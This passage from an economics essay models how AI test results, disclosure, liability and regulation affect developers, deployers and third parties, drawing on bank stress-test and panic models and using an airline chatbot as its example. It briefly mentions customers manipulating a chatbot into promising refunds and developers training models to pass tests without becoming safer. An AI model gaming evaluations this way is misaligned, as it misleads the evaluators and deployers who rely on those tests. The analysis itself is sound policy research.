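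The December statement fits the second row, because switching to the post-quantum standards protects a deployer whichever older algorithm is weak. A deployer can list the systems that still use older cryptography, ask its suppliers when they will switch, and start with data that has to stay secret for many years, because attackers may copy it now and decrypt it later. Without the details, though, the deployer may spend months replacing sound algorithms before it gets to the weak one. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the National Security Agency addressed its call for a faster switch to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems. These organisations might reasonably get more detail in private, so that they can replace the weakest systems first.

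Other warnings are less useful to deployers. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A hospital could respond by installing patches faster and keeping backups offline, which would help against most attacks. But it probably already knew these measures help, so the letter would change its decision only if it made the threat seem noticeably greater.

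For the refund trick, the developer could tell airlines that some customers can get the chatbot to promise refunds and how often this happened in tests, but withhold the wording that triggers it until there is a fix. Without knowing the wording, an airline could still have an employee approve any answer that promises a refund and let the chatbot send the rest, which would cost much less than reviewing every answer.

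## Third-party harm, panic and protection shared along the supply chain

A published test result can hurt people even if no attacker reads it. Suppose the airline's chatbot could mix up bookings and show passengers' personal details to strangers. Such leaks cost the airline 100 in complaints and lost business, and cost passengers 1,000 in fraud that the airline doesn't pay for. A test that saves the airline money can then raise the total cost to the airline and its passengers, even if the developer reports every result honestly.

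### How a useful test can harm outsiders

Suppose leaks at other companies have raised the prior to 0.25. Mitigation still costs 20 and prevents every loss, including the passengers'. Since 0.25 is above the threshold of 0.2, every deployer mitigates without a test, and no passenger is harmed.

Now the developer publishes the results of the 90%/10% test. Of 1,000 models, 250 are hazardous, and the test misses 25 of them. A clean result lowers a deployer's estimate of the probability that a model is hazardous to 25/700, or about 0.036, so deployers stop protecting the 700 models that pass. Their average cost per model falls from 20 to 8.5, a saving of 11.5. But the 25 missed hazards cost outsiders an average of 25 per model across all 1,000, so the average total cost rises from 20 to 33.5. A perfect test would save deployers 15 per model and harm nobody.

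The table shows tests with equal rates of missed hazards and false alarms.

| Both error rates | Deployers' cost | Outsiders' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40% | 19 | 100 | 119 |
| 20% | 12 | 50 | 62 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 25 | 33.5 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 12.5 | 19.3 |
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Deployers gain from every improvement in the test, but the total cost jumps once the error rates fall below about 43%, because a clean result is then just reliable enough for deployers to stop mitigating. The total cost falls back below 20 only when both error rates are under about 5.3%.

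This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, since the passengers don't make the decision. If the airline counted their losses as its own, it would mitigate whenever the probability of a hazard was above 20/1,100, or about 0.018. It would therefore mitigate even after a clean result, which leaves the probability at twice that.

At the original prior of 0.1, the same test helps outsiders. Without the test, deployers don't mitigate and outsiders lose 100 on average. The test cuts that average loss to 10. A mediocre test is therefore most dangerous when deployers would mitigate even without it.

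### Protecting the passengers

False alarms don't harm passengers, so the developer could make the test more sensitive. If it flags 99% of hazardous models but also 40% of benign ones, the total cost is about 13.7, compared with 20 without a test. Catching one more percentage point of hazardous models reduces the total cost 18 times as much as cutting false alarms by one point. But the airline's own cost is 11.2 with this test and 8.5 with the original, so a developer competing to sell to airlines has a reason to offer the original.

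A government could instead require mitigation whatever the test result. That brings the total back to 20, but deployers then spend 15 of it on benign models. A cheaper safeguard might do better. Suppose the airline can make passengers log in before the chatbot opens a booking, and that this costs 4 and prevents 90% of the passengers' losses but none of the airline's. If the law requires the login for every model that passes the 90%/10% test, the total is 13.8. The law could exempt deployers whose test brings the probability of a hazard in a passing model below 0.018. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the test would have to miss fewer than 5% of hazardous models.

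The third remedy is to charge deployers for the harm. An airline that must compensate passengers in full will mitigate after either result from the 90%/10% test, so the test no longer does any damage. The airline would also prefer the more sensitive test, because it would bear the passengers' losses. A partial charge can be enough, since after a clean result the airline mitigates if it would owe passengers more than 460. A small airline that could pay only 300 would still leave passengers unprotected. If victims could trace only half of the leaks to the airline, the charge would have to exceed 920.

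The developer could also keep the test results secret. This would protect passengers as well as the mandate does, but deployers would lose their saving of 11.5. Secrecy is hard to justify if a cheap safeguard or a better test is available.

### What bank stress tests add

So far, each deployer's cost has depended on its own decision. Banks depend on one another more, because they share risks and because a bank can fail when too many people expect it to. Regulators run stress tests to learn how well each bank would cope with a bad shock, then must decide how much to publish.

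In Goldstein and Leitner's model, a bank needs at least 1 unit of cash to avoid a further loss, such as having to give up a profitable project. It owns an asset of uncertain value, which it can sell to investors for a fixed price. The sale works like insurance because the investors take over the risk. The regulator knows roughly what each bank's asset is worth and commits in advance to a rule for scoring the banks.

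Suppose each bank needs to raise 1 by selling its asset. A third of banks have assets worth 1.2 on average, a third 0.8 and a third 0.5. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors will pay only about 0.83 for any bank's asset, so no bank can raise 1. If it publishes everything, only the strongest third can. The regulator does better by giving the banks at 1.2 and 0.8 the same high score. Their assets are worth 1 on average, so two thirds of banks can raise 1. If the average across all banks were 1 or more, the regulator could publish nothing, and full disclosure would cut the weak banks off from insurance.

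Which weak banks the regulator should include depends on how much each would gain and how far each would pull down the group's average. With normally distributed shocks, the regulator should start with the strongest of them. With some other distributions, it should start with the weakest, which are the most likely to run short of cash. Goldstein and Leitner also show that if the regulator counts the harm a failed bank does to the rest of society, it has more reason to shelter the banks whose failure would hurt outsiders most.

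The plan is harder to carry out if banks know their own strength. A bank with an asset worth 1.2 might refuse to sell for less than 1.1. The regulator can then give the high score to only a third of the banks at 0.8, because the average asset value in the high-score group must be at least 1.1. Goldstein and Leitner find that private information generally leads the regulator to disclose more. Strong banks must also trust the regulator not to add more weak banks to their group later.

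AI deployers that insure one another could benefit from coarse grades for the same reason. But a high grade doesn't stop a leaky chatbot from leaking, and it may lead the airline to stop checking the chatbot. A weak bank that sells its asset for 1, by contrast, is safe from a cash shortage because the investors now carry the risk.

### How a timely alert can stop a panic

A bank that could have survived may fail because its creditors panic. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) studies how a regulator can prevent this by promising to make an announcement soon. The simplest example has two creditors and a bank that may be good, medium or bad. A good bank survives and a bad one fails whatever the creditors do, but a medium bank survives only if both leave their money in.

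A creditor that withdraws at once gets 1, while one that never withdraws gets 2 if the bank survives and nothing if the bank fails. Suppose the bank has an 80% chance of being medium and a 10% chance each of being good or bad. If each creditor expects the other to stay, staying yields 1.8 on average, so both stay. If each expects the other to withdraw, staying yields only 0.2 on average, so both withdraw and a medium bank fails.

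Telling the creditors at the start that the bank isn't bad doesn't rule out a panic, because each may still fear that the other will leave. Basak and Zhou find that revealing the bank's exact condition at the start is the worst policy for a regulator that expects creditors to react in the worst plausible way, because every bank that a panic could bring down might then fail.

The regulator should instead promise to announce soon whether failure has become unavoidable. It would issue an alert if the bank was bad, or if it was medium and a creditor had already withdrawn. Suppose a creditor that waits for the announcement and then withdraws from a failing bank gets 0.95 instead of 1.

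A creditor that plans to withdraw regardless of what the regulator announces should do so immediately, since waiting can only cost it money. A creditor that waits must therefore intend to stay if there is no alert. So if no alert comes, each creditor that waited can expect any other that waited to stay too. Even if the other creditor withdraws at once, waiting is worth at least 2 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1.055, which is more than 1. Both creditors therefore wait, and only a bad bank fails.

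The argument holds only if creditors lose little by waiting, less than about 0.11 with these probabilities. Creditors must also see some chance that the bank will survive whatever others do, and some chance that it will fail whatever others do. Finally, the alert must take account of withdrawals that have already happened. In an earlier draft, Basak and Zhou (2022) point out that many real early-warning systems may not do this.

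### When many deployers leave one model

Deployers could start a similar rush. Suppose a developer has found a serious fault and can afford to fix it only if at least 60 of its 100 deployers keep paying. Leaving costs a deployer 20. Staying costs 5 if the fix arrives and 50 if it doesn't. A rumour that others are leaving could then drive away enough deployers to prevent the fix, even though they would all be better off if everyone stayed.

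The developer could promise to count the customers it has lost after a week and announce whether the fix is still possible. If leaving a week late adds 1 to a deployer's losses, deployers should wait as long as there is more than a 6.25% chance that the fix will arrive whatever the others do. The developer can easily count its remaining customers if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it lets deployers download the model.

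Deployers differ from creditors in other ways. An airline that cancels its subscription doesn't take money that the developer owes to other airlines, and the chatbot will work just as well for the others the next day. A large developer can probably pay for a fix out of other income. Deployers can also come back, whereas Basak and Zhou assume that withdrawals are irreversible and warn that alerts may work less well if they aren't. Panic is probably a serious risk only for small developers that depend on one model.

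Waiting is also more dangerous with AI. If losses build up evenly over a year and the probability of a hazard is 0.25, a week without mitigation adds an expected loss of about 0.5 for the airline and about 5 for its passengers. The passengers may be better off if the airline leaves early. The developer may also want customers to keep paying after it knows the fix will fail, while Basak and Zhou's regulator wants only to avoid a disaster. Customers could trust an alert from an outside evaluator more than one from the developer, and the airline could use a temporary safeguard while it waits.

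Congestion may be a more common problem than panic. Suppose a warning tells 100 deployers that there is a 50% chance of a hazard, so each expects to lose 50 if it stays with its current model. Switching to a rival's model costs each deployer 20, plus 0.4 for every deployer that switches, because the rival runs short of computing power and support staff. Deployers keep switching until switching costs as much as staying, which happens when 75 have moved. Every deployer then bears a cost of 50, the same as if nobody had switched. If only 38 had switched, the total cost to all deployers would have been about 560 lower.

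An alert can't prevent this because it works by convincing deployers that others will stay, which here makes leaving more attractive. The developer could instead help deployers move first if they have the most to lose, or arrange extra capacity with the rival before publishing the warning.

### Why the developer may invest too little in safety

Deployers would have less reason to leave if the AI model were safer, but somebody has to pay for the extra safety. In Tsoy's economic model, the developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each deployer over an access fee. Each deployer then decides whether to pay for more training of its own and, finally, how much to sell. The developer doesn't pay for accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because deployers will pay more for a safer model.

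The developer's training helps every deployer at once, though a deployer's own data may fit its business better. As a simplified example, suppose ten deployers each want a safety level of 10. Each unit of data a deployer collects raises its own level by one point, while n units collected by the developer raise every deployer's level by √n. Each unit costs 1, whoever collects it.

If the developer received everything that deployers save, it would collect 25 units and raise all ten by 5 points. If bargaining gives it only half of the savings, it collects 6.25 units and can raise all ten by only 2.5 points, so each deployer has to add 7.5 points instead of 5. All ten still reach a level of 10, but the total cost is 81.25 units instead of 75.

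Deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more training. But they bargain separately over access, and none of them has to pay for what the extra training is worth to the whole group. Tsoy suggests that a government could correct this by subsidising the developer's training and taxing the companies that benefit.

### Why competing deployers may invest more than their industry wants

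A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but much of its gain is a loss to those rivals.

In Tsoy's model, when ten deployers offer moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accidents halve as training data doubles, cutting one deployer's costs raises its own profit four times as much as it raises the industry's. If the developer does little training, these deployers aim for twice the safety level that would maximise the industry's profit.

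Deployers aren't necessarily too careful, though. Their level is only about 3% above the best one if buyers' gains from cheaper services count, and neither comparison includes harm that companies don't pay for. In an appendix, Tsoy includes such harm when it falls on consumers. If it is ten times the deployers' own accident costs, as in the passenger example, and training can remove all of it, the best level is about three times what deployers choose. Harm that training can't remove lowers the best level, because a safer model sells more and so causes more of that harm.

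In Tsoy's model, if the developer takes on some of the deployers' liability and the total stays the same, the developer raises its fees by the amount it expects to pay, and nobody invests more or less in safety. Adding liability for harm that nobody currently pays for does change investment, and usually raises it if training can prevent most of the harm.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

In Tsoy's model, a government's minimum safety level for deployers' products has no effect if it is below the level deployers already choose. A higher minimum increases investment, unless it is so strict that companies give up on the technology. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak minimum can make products less safe.

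In their model, a developer and a deployer agree on how to divide the revenue before either invests in safety. The developer then makes the product somewhat safe, and the deployer makes it safer. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level reaches 0.5.

Now the government requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49. If the developer adds nothing, the deployer must supply all 0.49 and still makes a tiny profit. The developer gets half of the revenue without any costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a weaker rule can do more damage. For example, a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38.

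The backfiring depends on two assumptions that Tsoy doesn't make. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a deployer without a legal minimum adds 0.25 however little the developer has done, so the developer can't leave all the work to the deployer. A legal minimum makes that possible. Tsoy's deployers aim for a fixed level and make up any shortfall even without a law, so a weak law gives the developer no new opportunity to shift work to them.

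The result also depends on when the two sides bargain. With the split already fixed, a developer that does less work keeps the same share. If the two sides instead set a flat fee after the developer had invested, a developer that had done little would have to accept a lower fee. In this example, changing either assumption stops the rule from backfiring.

Tsoy's assumptions seem closer to the airline's situation, since the airline can add human review until it is satisfied and can renegotiate when its contract ends. But a small airline that pays a published price can't negotiate a discount for poor safety. If it also lacks the skills to make up for the developer's neglect, a rule aimed only at airlines could let the developer do less about safety.

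Regulating both sides avoids the problem. Laufer and colleagues show that if the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the final product, each side's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the law, each side would like the other to promise more safety, but neither could trust the promise.

### What changes if only the developer knows the risk

Both models assume that everyone knows how safe the developer has made its AI model and what that safety is worth. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that decline predictably with more training. Private information would affect the two models differently.

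In the ten-deployer example, the developer collected data because it could charge higher fees for a safer model. If deployers can't see how much it collected, it can save money by collecting none and still charge the same. Deployers will expect this, so they will refuse to pay extra and will each collect 10 units themselves. The total cost rises from 81.25 to 100.

A test that showed deployers the true safety level would therefore save 18.75 without revealing any new hazard. The developer would get only 6.25 of that saving, so it wouldn't pay for a test that costs 10. Precision also matters. If a noisy report made fees rise by only half as much as they should, the developer would collect about 1.6 units, and the total cost would be about 89.

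In the example by Laufer and colleagues, hiding the developer's investment from the deployer can make products safer. The developer cuts its investment because the deployer will see the cut and fill the gap. If the deployer can't see the cut and expects the developer to add 0.25 as before, the deployer will add only 0.25 itself. A developer that secretly did nothing would then have a product at 0.25 and a profit of 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it earns by investing. It therefore keeps investing, and the weak rule does no harm. Publishing a precise test of the developer's model could make the weak rule backfire again. Secrecy helps only if buyers can tell how safe the final product is, because otherwise neither the developer nor the deployer earns more by improving it.

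Who is liable also matters when the developer has private information. Suppose a model passes the more sensitive test from the passenger example. An airline then puts the probability of a hazard at about 0.55%, so it would accept liability for the passengers' losses in return for a discount of about 5.5. A developer that knew its model was one of the few missed hazards would give that discount to avoid owing 1,000. If the developer had to keep the liability, it would have a strong reason to warn the airline instead.

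Once fees or legal duties depend on a test, developers may also train their models to pass it without making them safer. Bank regulators have the same problem. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams) finds that banks game the test if the regulator reveals its stress-test model, but that if the model is secret, banks may avoid useful investments for fear of failing. An AI evaluator could publish the types of hazard it tests for and its error rates, but keep the exact questions secret. Developers would then know what to improve without being able to train on the questions.
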